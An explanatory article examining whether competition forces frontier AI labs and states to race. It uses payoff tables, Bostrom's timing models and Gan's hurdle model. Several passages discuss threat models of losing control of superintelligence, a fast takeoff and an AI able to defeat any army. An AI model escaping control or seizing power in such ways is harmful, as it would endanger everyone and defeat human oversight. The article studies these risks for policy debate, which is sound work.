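# Competitive pressure and the speed of frontier AI development: whether racing is necessary, and what other values would require

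## What the claim of competitive necessity says

Frontier AI is the most capable general-purpose artificial intelligence at a given time. Frontier models write prose and computer code, answer questions in most fields and increasingly carry out long tasks on their own. A handful of companies, known as labs, develop them. The best known in the United States are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta, and their Chinese rivals include DeepSeek and Moonshot. Executives and politicians often defend the speed of this work by saying that somebody else will do it anyway. The full version of this argument, the necessity claim, is that competition leaves a lab or a country no acceptable choice but to develop frontier AI as fast as it can.

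The claim persisted even after the heads of several leading American labs called for slower development in September 2026. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI wanted to slow down without some assurance that the other would not take advantage, according to Martin's *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* (2026), an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American policy institute.

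### What labs and states compete for

A lab needs customers, capital, skilled researchers and chips. Training a model, the process by which it learns from data, and serving it to customers both require very large numbers of specialised chips. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) records that developers have announced hundreds of billions of dollars of spending on data centres, betting that computing power will remain important. Investors who supply such sums watch the pace of development. Martin notes that Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to list their shares at valuations above a trillion dollars, though OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that safety concerns would delay his company's listing. AI shares fell in the days after the calls for a slowdown.

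*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, which Askell, Brundage and Hadfield wrote in 2019 while all three worked at OpenAI, gives commercial reasons for wanting to be first. The first company with a new kind of system can win a larger share of the market and then keep it, because customers find it costly to switch. It can also secure hardware, data and research talent before they become scarce. Companies may race perpetually to stay ahead, and a small gap between them gives each a reason to hurry.

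Governments compete for some of the same inputs, with military power and national security at stake. *2028* (2026), Anthropic's policy paper on the United States and China, argues that more chips allow more experiments, experiments yield better algorithms, and the resulting models help to build their successors, so an advantage in computing power grows into a durable lead. A government that controls a model with a new skill, such as finding software vulnerabilities or coordinating swarms of drones, could put it to military use within weeks. Anthropic wants the United States and its allies to secure a lead of 12 to 24 months, measured as the time a follower needs to reach the leader's current capability. Some advocates of racing go further and expect the winner to gain a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning enough superiority to dominate every other power.

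Recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build better AI models, which then build better ones, strengthens both versions of the claim. If the leader's model speeds up the leader's next round of research, a gap of a few months could widen. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026), writing as Anthropic's chief executive, said this process had made AI advance drastically faster since about the summer. He took this as a reason to slow down, but someone who fears arriving second can take it as a reason to hurry.

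Commercial and national rivalry differ in what the loser risks and in who could stop the race. A lab that falls behind may lose its customers, its staff and perhaps its independence, whereas a state fears for its security. A government could impose a speed limit on all the labs in its country at once. Governments have used little of that power. Bengio and colleagues found in February 2026 that most efforts to manage AI risk remained voluntary, though a few jurisdictions had begun to write some practices into law. No comparable authority exists above the United States and China, a condition political scientists call anarchy. *Cooperation under the security dilemma* (Jervis, 1978), the classic study of how one state's efforts to protect itself can threaten another, starts from that condition.

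Public debate mixes the rivalry between labs with the rivalry between countries. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) notes that OpenAI has opposed some regulation, including rules on copyrighted material, on the grounds that it would hurt the United States in its competition with China. President Trump has warned that tighter safety rules could give China an advantage, according to Open Magazine's *AI's Brake War* (2026). Separating the two rivalries shows which argument applies to which policy. A law that slowed all American labs equally would barely change their positions relative to one another, so a lab that opposes such a law on competitive grounds has to appeal to foreign rivals.

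### The four premises

The necessity claim rests on four premises:

1. Arriving first brings a large and lasting advantage.
2. Slowing down forfeits that advantage.
3. Rivals will not slow down.
4. Losing is worse than the added risk of haste.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reconstruct the case for a national race along similar lines. Its supporters assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI), which matches the most competent humans in every cognitive field, is feasible soon; that it would give whoever controls it a decisive strategic advantage; that a nation's security and prosperity depend on who gets that advantage; and that some other power is racing or probably will. Their version does not state the second premise in the earlier list, but anyone who already thinks in terms of a race assumes that the slower competitor loses.

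The first premise is about both how large the advantage is and how long it lasts. Haste might be necessary if the advantage were a lead that rivals could never close, but not if it were only a few months of higher sales.

The second premise links speed to that prize. Labs usually apply it to unilateral restraint, which means slowing down while rivals remain free to continue. According to a Fudan University summary of an Anthropic report on a possible pause, a lab that halts while its competitors advance falls behind technically and commercially, and does not achieve its safety aims either. On this view, the lab's restraint makes the world no safer, because someone else builds the dangerous system.

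People support the third premise, about what rivals will do, with one argument about incentives and another about the nature of invention. Employees of leading AI companies have made the first argument. More than 1,200 of them signed a petition in the summer of 2026 asking Washington to back an international mechanism for slowing AI, and according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), they acknowledged that no lab could ease off alone because of "intense competitive pressure". Martin describes the second as a collective fatalism in the industry, a belief that if a technology is possible, someone will eventually invent it.

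The fourth premise compares two bad outcomes. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) use an invented example to show how this comparison can favour a very dangerous choice. Suppose the United States is about to build superintelligence, an AI far beyond human ability in nearly every task, and puts the chance of losing control of it at 10%. If it holds back, it believes there is a 20% chance that China will build one, ending in either loss of control or Chinese military supremacy, outcomes it considers equally bad. Because holding back seems riskier, the United States builds the system and accepts a 10% risk to human survival. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) similarly forecasts that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable.

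The answer depends on whose losses are counted. Part of the danger created by one lab's speed, called the hazard externality, falls on people outside the lab, and a lab that considers only its own interests will ignore it. Haste can therefore satisfy the fourth premise when only the lab's losses are counted, even if it would not when everyone's are.

### Explaining haste, excusing it, and having no alternative

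Three statements often pass for one another in this debate: that competition explains haste, that it excuses haste, and that it leaves no alternative.

Askell and colleagues explain how competition can cause companies to neglect safety. When several companies are working on a similar system, one of them can move faster by cutting its spending on safety. This improves its expected place in the race and worsens everyone else's, which gives the others a reason to cut as well. The result is a race to the bottom, in which each competitor lowers its safety effort because the others do. The three researchers nonetheless thought that companies could cooperate to prevent it, so they accepted that competition explains haste without concluding that companies have no alternative.

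Excusing a competitor for racing is a moral judgement, so it needs a moral premise about how much harm to others the competitor may risk to protect itself. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum similarly distinguish the view that racing serves a nation's interest from the view that the nation morally ought to race. The moral view also requires that the nation's victory would be much better for the world.

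The claim that there is no alternative is the strongest of the three statements and the actual claim of necessity. It is true only if slowing down alone, reaching an agreement with rivals and accepting a common rule are each impossible or unacceptable. An executive who shows that the company was under heavy pressure has explained its conduct, but has not yet shown that these options were ruled out.

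### Two games, two remedies

Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can describe the problem compactly. Two competitors, A and B, which may be labs or states, each choose either to race or to restrain themselves. In each cell of the tables below, the first number is A's payoff and the second is B's. A player that knows what the other will do can find its best choice from the order of its payoffs alone. If it has to guess, the sizes of the payoffs can matter too.

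The first table is the prisoner's dilemma, with the numbers that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use to express the case for racing.

| Prisoner's dilemma | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is better for A in both cases, and the same is true for B, so both race and get 2 each, although they would get 3 each if both held back.

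*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay on the web forum LessWrong, illustrates this pattern with a simple arms race. Building a weapon costs 1, and a country that has one can take 2 from an opponent that doesn't. A lone builder therefore gains 1 and its opponent loses 2. Each country loses 1 if both build, and nothing changes if neither does. Whatever its opponent does, a country ends up 1 better off by building. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) also starts from a prisoner's dilemma to model the race between the United States and China.

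Katzke and Futerman use a different game, which they call a trust dilemma (also known as the stag hunt or the assurance game).

| Assurance game | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| **A races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

(Read in the usual way, their printed table gives the 2 to the player who restrains alone. Their explanation requires the reverse, and the numbers here follow the explanation.)

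Here, if B restrains itself, A does best to do the same, because it gets 10 rather than 2. If B races, A should race too, because it gets 1 rather than 0. The game has two stable outcomes, shared restraint and a shared race, and both players prefer shared restraint. It differs from the prisoner's dilemma only in that a player facing a restrained rival does better by restraining itself than by racing. In both games, a player that restrains itself while its rival races gets the worst outcome.

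The difference between the two games determines what could end the race. If A believes that B will hold back with probability *p*, A should hold back when doing so has the higher average payoff. In the assurance game, the average payoff is 10*p* for restraint and 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*, for racing, so A should hold back if *p* is greater than one ninth, about 11%. In the prisoner's dilemma, the average payoff is 3*p* for restraint and 4*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + 2*p*, for racing. Restraint would have the higher payoff only if *p* were greater than 2, which is impossible, so A does better by racing even if it is certain that B will hold back.

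Players in an assurance game therefore need confidence in one another. Verification, meaning any way to check that a rival keeps its word, can provide that confidence without changing the payoffs. In a prisoner's dilemma, someone has to change the payoffs, for instance by penalising whoever races. A penalty of 3 turns the racer's 4 and 2 into 1 and −1, and restraint becomes the better choice whatever the rival does. A penalty of 1.5 turns them into 2.5 and 0.5, which converts the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game, where trust can be enough for both players to choose restraint. Askell and colleagues observe that any change that solves a prisoner's dilemma would also solve an assurance game, but not the reverse.

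The premise that rivals will not slow down also means something different in each game. In a prisoner's dilemma it follows from the payoffs, while in an assurance game it is an expectation that can come true because both sides hold it.

### Growth-first norms and two alternatives

Growth-first norms are working rules that rank capability, users, revenue and release dates above other aims when they conflict. For example, a team that finds a fault a week before a launch would launch on time and fix the fault later. The necessity claim is one possible justification for such rules, but a company without rivals might also adopt them because it wanted to grow.

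Human-centred design starts from the needs, abilities and control of the people affected, and tests the product against those criteria. A lab using this approach might judge a tool for nurses by whether nurses caught its mistakes and could overrule it, and would put less weight on its score on a general test of ability. This alternative changes what a lab builds and for whom, but does not by itself determine how fast the lab should work.

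Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use the term "capability restraint" for the capacity to stop, inhibit and steer the development and use of AI. Restraint can mean a pause, which halts some or all capability development for a period, or pacing, which slows the growth of capabilities without stopping it. Amodei describes pacing as taking enough time to make models safe and to let outside evaluators confirm it, while training continues. He presents it as an addition to Anthropic's older "race to the top" strategy, which rests on the hope that a leading lab's good practices will spread because staff, customers and the public reward them.

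### Which evidence can test which premise

Measurements of how quickly followers catch up bear most directly on the first two premises. If followers match each new model within months and take the leader's customers, the advantage of arriving first is short-lived. Growing leads would be evidence that it lasts. The same measurements help estimate how much a lab would lose from a delay of a given length. Cases where labs held back a model are further evidence, since researchers can check whether those labs lost customers, staff or position.

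That record also tests the premise that rivals will not slow down, because it shows whether competitors kept going when one stopped. The histories of earlier technologies, in which some rivals raced and others accepted limits, provide similar evidence over longer periods. Laboratory experiments, in which volunteers play race games for small stakes, can show whether people hold back when they expect others to. Surveys of employees, executives and the public measure how many would accept a slower pace, and on what conditions.

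The fourth premise is the hardest to observe, because nobody has yet lost such a race or suffered the worst that haste might bring. Analysts can use strategic arguments to examine what losing would involve and who would bear the danger. They can use mathematical models to calculate how large the danger must be before racing is no longer worthwhile, given assumptions about the prize and the rival. They can survey experts to estimate how large the danger is.

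## The strategic arguments for and against racing

President Trump rejected the September 2026 calls for a slower pace within two days. He told reporters that whoever wins with AI wins, according to Stanciuc's *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (2026). Other defenders of speed give fuller reasons, four of which recur: a rival will build the technology anyway, democracies must stay ahead of authoritarian states, a careful lab has to be at the frontier to influence the others, and delay leads to preventable deaths. These reasons support different premises of the claim that racing is necessary, and not all of them justify maximum speed.

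### A rival will build it anyway

David Sacks was the White House's adviser on AI until March 2026 and now chairs the president's council of science and technology advisers. Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026) reports that in July he cited Kimi K3, a strong model from the Chinese lab Moonshot, as a reason for the United States not to slow down or make labs wait for official approval. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that when the American labs called for a slower pace in September, he was among those who replied that slowing down lets less scrupulous adversaries catch up. If he is right, American restraint affects only who wins, which would support the second and third premises, that slowing down forfeits the advantage and that rivals will not slow down.

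This prediction is correct only if the rival can build the system, wants to, and would finish at about the same time no matter what the leader does.

The Chinese model Kimi K3 is good evidence of Chinese developers' ability. In *An open letter to David Sacks*, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who often criticises the AI industry, accepts that China is closing the gap but denies that American regulation is the reason. His denial is plausible, since most American safety measures were still voluntary.

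China's intentions are less clear. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung see neither the level of secrecy and technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race nor any obvious public sign that Beijing is trying to reach superintelligence first. Public evidence cannot rule out a secret project, although Katzke and Futerman think the huge data centres it would need would make it very hard to hide.

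The prediction's weakest assumption is that the rival's speed does not depend on the leader's. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that a follower can train a model on the outputs of the leader's model, a technique called distillation, and that well-resourced states can probably steal a model outright. Some of the follower's speed therefore comes from the leader, and a leader that slows down gives its followers less to copy.

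Sacks himself undercut the prediction in September. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he told the two companies they were the frontier and could simply agree not to build superintelligence. If they are the frontier, such an agreement would delay superintelligence at least until somebody else caught up. Amodei likewise warns, in a passage that Berkowitz quotes, that Chinese projects will pull ahead if democracies slow down by more than their lead over China. The prediction is fairly strong for one American lab acting alone, but much weaker for all of them acting together while their lead lasts.

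### "Someone else will" as an excuse

Even if a lab correctly predicts that a competitor would build the same technology anyway, that does not settle whether the lab may build it. A burglar cannot defend himself by pointing out that another burglar was on his way. If that defense worked, every burglar could use it, and nobody would be responsible for the burglary. Labs that cite one another to justify racing are in a similar position.

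A more serious version of the argument appeals to consequences. If the same system would appear at the same time and with the same dangers anyway, one lab's abstention protects nobody. But a lab that joins the race usually changes something, such as when a capability arrives or how much pressure other labs face. The argument also excuses only what a rival would have done anyway, so if a rival would have built the system in a year, that does not excuse building it in six months.

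Many people who say "someone else will" mean that someone else would do it worse. That argument needs evidence that the builder they favor is more careful than the others, by enough to outweigh the extra competition that builder creates. The arguments for a democratic lead and for a careful lab at the frontier both take this form.

Anyone who races only because rivals do should welcome a rule that binds the rivals too, but Sacks does not. Constantin reports that Sacks told the labs to stop seeking an exemption from antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors, and to stop asking for a government approval process. He thinks product liability and market pressure already discipline them. This position is coherent for someone who considers the danger modest, but it means that Chinese competition is not his only reason for opposing limits.

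Even in wartime, people have not always accepted rivalry as an excuse for every risk. Katzke and Futerman recall the physicist Arthur Compton, who said it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk the first atomic test vaporising the atmosphere. They call his view extreme and do not rely on it.

### The case for a democratic lead

Anthropic holds that democracies must lead in developing and deploying AI because whoever leads can shape the rules and norms that govern it. Amodei adds that a democratic company that declines to build the technology may leave it to authoritarian powers. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the case more urgently in 2024, writing that the free world's survival would be at stake. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces how three ideas spread among American officials after ChatGPT's release: that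 AGI was near, that it would arrive suddenly, and that whoever built it first would gain lasting dominance.

Katzke and Futerman accept the assumptions behind racing to build superintelligence, but argue that they make a race self-defeating. The assumptions are that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and act to survive. If so, a state that races has to avoid three dangers.

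A state that tries to win the race must first avoid a war. A rival that expects to be at its mercy has reason to attack its data centres before the system is finished. The rival will not attack if it does not grasp what is happening, but then it is not racing either, and the main reason for haste disappears. The leading state can try to keep the project secret, though this would be difficult at such a scale. The rival may also hold back because it thinks it can still win, but then the race is too close for either side to spare time for safety. Better security would stop the rival from keeping pace by stealing the research, but that would give it more reason to attack.

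The racing state must then keep control of the system it has built, because a system that could defeat any army could also defeat that state's own. The system's capabilities would probably have to grow extremely fast to give one state a decisive advantage over all others, and that speed would leave very little time to develop ways of controlling it.

Finally, the winner's political system has to survive. The few people in charge of the AI system would have the same superiority over their own country's courts, legislature and army as over foreign states, so a country that raced to protect democracy could lose its own democracy.

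This argument challenges the fourth premise, that losing is worse than the added risk of haste. Its strength is that supporters of racing cannot easily answer it by assuming AI will matter less. If AI brings only gradual military gains, the dangers shrink, but so does the reason to race. The threat of war is the argument's least certain step. Rendall and colleagues note that policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and that it is hard to imagine the United States or China attacking a nuclear power over apparently harmless research. They add that states may still run such risks when they fear a decisive shift in power, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis.

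Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also dispute the first premise, that arriving first brings a large and lasting advantage. They imagine AI progress as a series of capability levels. A state at level 30 might be able to dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29. Distillation, theft and sabotage help keep followers close, so the winner of a race may not gain the advantage that justified racing.

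Their payoff tables show why this doubt matters. To reflect the dangers of haste, they lower each side's payoff from 2 to 1 when both race. The game is still a prisoner's dilemma, because a side that holds back while its rival races gets 0. It becomes an assurance game only if the payoff for racing alone also falls, from 4 to below the 3 for mutual restraint, either because the prize is smaller than it seemed or because a lone racer also faces serious danger. They concede that racing may be warranted against an opponent that is certain to race, but they consider such certainty implausible.

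Some critics accept that the United States needs to keep up in AI but question what it needs to lead in. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the country cannot simply stop while China continues. He asks how a slightly better model would lead to military domination, given the importance of manufacturing, energy, minerals and alliances. If AI became powerful enough to make those irrelevant, he sees no reason to assume the United States would still control it.

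The argument for a democratic lead also does not settle how to get one. Anthropic says that democracies already have a substantial lead in computing power and mainly need to avoid squandering it, partly by denying chips to China. A state that keeps its lead this way has more room to slow AI development at home.

### Technologies with and without a finish line

In *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, an Astral Codex Ten essay from the period of GPT-4, the blogger Scott Alexander questions whether AI is a race at all. He argues that Edison, Benz and Ford grew rich, but nobody won electricity or cars in a way that changed the balance of power, and every developed country now has both. Nuclear weapons were different because a country either had them or did not. In his view, a country two years behind in AI has slightly worse AI, much as a country without stealth bombers still has bombers.

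Alexander allows one exception, a "fast takeoff", in which an AI system improves itself so quickly that a lead of months becomes overwhelming. But nobody would then have time to correct the system's faults between versions, so alignment, the work of making AI do what people intend, would matter more than anything else. He objects to people who dismiss alignment by saying that AI is an ordinary technology and then reject any delay by saying that AI is a race.

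The best reply is that a race does not need a finish line. In *AI Race*, a guest article for the newsletter ChinaTalk, Prasad and Welch distinguish definite races, such as a marathon, from indefinite ones, such as the contest between Britain and Germany to build battleships before the First World War. In an indefinite race, no victory is permanent, but falling behind is dangerous at any time. They fear that if China developed transformative AI first, its economy could get further ahead of America's each year, and they note that the Allies' larger economies eventually decided the Second World War.

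They also warn that even a brief Chinese advantage could be dangerous. Leaders who think their country's position is about to worsen may feel they must act now or never, a pressure the historian Nick Mulder calls "temporal claustrophobia". If China caught up with the United States but did not expect to keep pace, Xi Jinping might think he would soon lose his chance to attack Taiwan.

Alexander's essay partly anticipates this, since he accepts that AI could tip the balance of a badly timed war. Prasad and Welch make that possibility concrete, and theirs is the strongest defence of the first two premises that does not depend on superintelligence. However, their argument requires that a small gap between models affect the wider economy or the armed forces, and that Chinese leaders notice and risk a war because of it. The historical cases in the article also point to a danger in racing. Japan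 attacked the United States in 1941 because its leaders expected their position to get worse, and an American lead that grew every year could put the same pressure on Beijing.

Prasad and Welch want the United States to extend its lead unless concerns about existential safety become overwhelming. They therefore disagree with the critics of racing partly about how large the danger is now.

### Leading in order to influence

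*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) gives the fullest account of the race to the top. Other companies can adopt the safety techniques that Anthropic publishes, and they also have to compete with it for staff. When new recruits chose Anthropic because of a particular responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He reports that once a few have done this, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and journalists sometimes have a similar effect.

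He denies that this means rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. He argues that a leading company has more influence, but concedes that being ahead "accelerates the field" and notes that the strategy works to some extent for a company that is not in front. His argument therefore supports staying close enough to the frontier for recruits and rivals to care what the company does. It supports the first premise much less, because it does not require the company to arrive first.

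The evidence for the strategy is mainly Amodei's own experience, and he has an obvious interest in the answer. Judging whether Anthropic has reduced the overall risk requires a comparison with a world in which it never existed. The mechanism is also likely to work better for some practices than for others. A rival can publish a safety report or adopt a better test without weakening its position much, but it could lose customers if it copied a slower pace. Amodei seems to recognise this, since he relies on common limits and government action to control the pace.

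Jacob Coxon, who worked on training models at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, resigned in September 2026. Mok (2026), in *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About*, quotes his announcement that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives". This is one employee's judgement, but he had seen both labs from inside. Transformer's *Dario Amodei's warnings don't add up* objects that Amodei warns about non-democratic countries with large data centres while letting such countries invest in his company. If competing at the frontier requires their money, then gaining influence this way also strengthens some of the governments he fears.

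### The cost of delay

A slower pace also postpones whatever good AI would do. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. He still wants to slow down, but others draw a different conclusion from such losses. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* did much to publicise the danger of losing control of AI, now compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. He notes in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) that about 170,000 people die every day, and that superintelligence might cure most of what kills them.

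His simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. He assumes that the average person has 40 years left to live. If superintelligence could reduce everyone's risk of death to that of a healthy 20-year-old, life expectancy would rise to about 1,400 years. Let *x* be the probability that the launch kills everyone at once. Launching increases life expectancy if

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

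which holds whenever *x* is below about 97%. That figure depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average person's remaining life, for a total of 60, the same calculation would give a limit of 33%.

Nearly everyone who wants a slower pace proposes waiting, and few propose never building advanced AI, so when to build it matters more than whether to. Suppose that a launch today has an 80% chance of success. Bostrom's models assume that people have an average of 40 years left to live and that 2.5% of them die each year. Leaving aside discounting and quality of life, a year's wait is then worthwhile if it raises the chance of success above 82% (0.80 divided by 0.975). His figure of 170,000 deaths a day is about 0.8% of the world's population a year, which lowers the threshold to just under 81%. If a year of safety work can reduce the danger by a few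 percentage points, waiting is better even after counting the people who die during the delay.

Bostrom's more detailed models often recommend some delay too. He argues that safety researchers would learn fastest just after AGI became technically possible, when they could study the actual system. Under many of his assumptions, the best plan is to reach that point quickly and then pause for months or a few years before full deployment, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". A close race would make pausing hardest at that point, which is when he thinks a pause is most valuable.

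His argument would apply equally to a company with no rivals, so it cannot show that competition leaves no alternative to racing. It can still support haste, and it makes the fourth premise more plausible by adding the deaths caused by delay to the harms of slowing down.

Bostrom counts only the interests of people alive today, and says in the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that a full judgement would have to include other important factors. Someone who also values future generations will accept a much longer wait for a small reduction in the risk of extinction. However, McAleese (2022) argues in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* that delay tends to lower the total risk if AI is more dangerous than all other threats to humanity combined, but to raise it if superintelligence would mainly protect people from those threats. Häggström, a Swedish mathematician,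 reads both Bostrom's paper and an essay by Amodei as arguments for acceleration, which he calls "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

Bostrom acknowledges that, among people alive today, those who are old, ill or poor have more reason to want an early launch than those who are young and comfortable.

### Speed for the sake of safety

Some advocates of racing accept that AI is very dangerous and consider this a reason to hurry. Aschenbrenner wanted the United States to build a "healthy lead" and then use part of it for safety work when AI began to improve itself. Rendall and colleagues reply that his plan assumes that China would not attack first and that the American government would want to use its lead this way. They see little sign that the Trump administration would. The plan also requires a country that has sacrificed much to get ahead to slow down voluntarily when its lead is most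 valuable.

A better argument is that safety researchers need advanced models to study. Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because researching the dangers of advanced AI on the models of that time was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He now calls current models a "gold mine" for such research and believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. The argument once favoured speed, but it now supports studying the available models before replacing them.

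Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that if a race doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long to work with each generation of models. Research that detects danger is also of little use if competitive pressure keeps the lab from stopping. Some dangers, such as misuse of AI, preventive war and a gradual transfer of power to machines, are not technical, and the laws and treaties to prevent them take time to negotiate, however good the models are.

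### Disputes of fact and disputes of value

Better evidence could resolve some of these disagreements, but others would remain.

| Argument for speed | Question of fact | Question of value |
|---|---|---|
| A rival will build it anyway | How soon would rivals arrive if the leader slowed down? | May someone cause a harm because others would have caused it? |
| Democracies must lead | Does a lead in AI produce lasting military superiority? | How bad is domination by a rival compared with losing control of AI? |
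| A careful lab must be at the frontier | Do rivals copy its safety practices more than its speed? | How much risk may a lab impose on the public to gain influence? |
| Delay costs lives | How quickly does extra time reduce the danger? | How much do future generations count? |

Katzke and Futerman's example for the fourth premise shows how much a value judgement can matter. In it, the United States either builds superintelligence, with a 10% risk of losing control, or holds back, with a 20% chance that China builds it instead. Suppose that a Chinese system would carry the same 10% risk, and that loss of control counts as a loss of 100 and Chinese supremacy as a loss of *v*. Building then has an expected loss of 10, and holding back has an expected loss of 0.2 × (0.1 × 100 + 0.9*v*), or 2 + 0.18*v*. An official who considers Chinese supremacy as bad as losing control sets *v* at 100, gets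 an expected loss of 20 from holding back, and builds. An official who accepts the same risk estimates but sets *v* below about 44 holds back.

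## What mathematical models of the race show

The official in Katzke and Futerman's example treats the chance that China will build superintelligence as a fixed number. In practice, each competitor's plans depend partly on what it expects its rivals to do. Economists and AI researchers model this mathematically by looking for an equilibrium, a set of choices in which no competitor could do better by changing only its own. The models can show which assumptions about the prize, the danger and the rivals would make racing a lab's best choice. Because the result depends on those assumptions, the models cannot prove that labs have to race.

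### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) began this line of work. It models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and *µ*, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's system works with a probability equal to the team's safety level. Otherwise it causes a disaster that leaves every team with nothing. A success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − *e* to every other team, where *e*, or "enmity", measures how much a team minds losing. If *e* is 1, a rival's success is as bad for a team as a disaster.

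Suppose that there are *n* teams, that none of them knows how capable anyone is, and that all choose the same safety level *s*. Each then wins with probability 1/*n*. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*µ*, and winning instead of losing is worth *se*. The cut also makes the team's own victory more dangerous, which costs it *ε*/*n*. The gain and the cost balance when

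*s* = *µ* / (*en*),

and teams take every precaution if this comes to 1 or more. With *µ* and *e* both equal to 1, two teams choose a safety level of one half, and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams it is 80%. If the two teams lower their enmity to 0.5, they choose full safety and the danger disappears.

Sharing the prize has a similar effect. In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) added to the model a rule that every team promises to donate part of any enormous profits to good causes. For two teams with maximum enmity that know each other's capabilities, again with *µ* equal to 1, the formulas give a 67% chance of disaster without the promise. The chance falls to 42% if the winner donates half its profits to causes that both teams value as highly as their own success.

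*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are split among more firms, each firm puts a larger share of its own into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous. Above a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though the expected value of reaching AGI is negative. In the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Dziuda explained that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well take part and hope to win. An executive can therefore warn about AI and still spend billions on it without contradiction. Bueno de Mesquita added that a firm in this position may ask for regulation out of self-interest, because a limit on every firm relieves it of the pressure to keep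 up.

### The hurdle for one more month of delay

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much faster labs would go in a race than under a common rule limiting every lab's speed. The model covers a "takeoff period", which starts with an AI that automates machine-learning engineering and ends with one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab devotes a fixed share of its computing power to capability research. A larger share shortens the period, which leaves less time for safety research. Safety research makes every later stage less dangerous, and in Gan's baseline a year of it removes almost two thirds of the danger at each one. A catastrophe at any lab destroys what all of them stood to gain.

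Gan measures the benefit of delay by how much one more month would reduce the hazard, the accumulated danger of catastrophe. When the hazard is small, it is nearly the same as the probability of catastrophe. The "hurdle" is the reduction that a lab requires before it accepts another month of delay. For labs in a race, it is

*Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*.

The symbols have these meanings and baseline values:

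- *N* is the number of labs, set at 3.
- *r* is the rate at which a lab discounts later income, set at 0.25% a month.
- *κ* (kappa) measures how strongly an early arrival improves a lab's chance of winning the commercial prize. At the baseline value of 0.075 a month, a one-year head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by 2.5.
- *π* is the part of the industry's final value that goes to the winner as a prize, set at 0.5. The labs share the other half equally, whoever wins.

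To apply the formula to one lab, let its guaranteed stake be worth 1, so that the prize is worth 3. Three level labs each have a one-third chance of the prize, so each expects 2 in total if there is no catastrophe. Arriving a month earlier raises a lab's chance of winning by about 1.7 percentage points, which is worth 0.05, or 2.5% of its expected total. The lab also gets its money a month sooner, which is worth another 0.25%. A month of delay therefore costs the lab 2.75% of its expected total.

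The lab weighs this loss against the reduction in danger. If it delays alone, the industry's hazard falls by only a third as much as it would if all three labs delayed, and the lab ignores what the reduction is worth to the other two. Delay is therefore worthwhile for the lab only if a month's delay by all three would cut the hazard by at least three times 2.75%, or 8.25%. The formula gives the same total, 0.75% (3 × 0.25%) plus 7.5% (0.075 × 2 × 0.5), which Gan rounds to 8.3%.

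Under a common rule, all the labs arrive together, so delay does not change anyone's chance of winning, and each lab benefits from the whole reduction in hazard. Only discounting still counts against delay, and the hurdle drops to 0.25%. The hazard externality accounts for 0.5 percentage points of the difference between the two hurdles, and the contest for the prize accounts for the other 7.5.

Gan's scenarios turn these hurdles into speeds and risks:

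| Scenario | Computing power used for capability research | Length of takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four racing labs | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three racing labs | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Two racing labs | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
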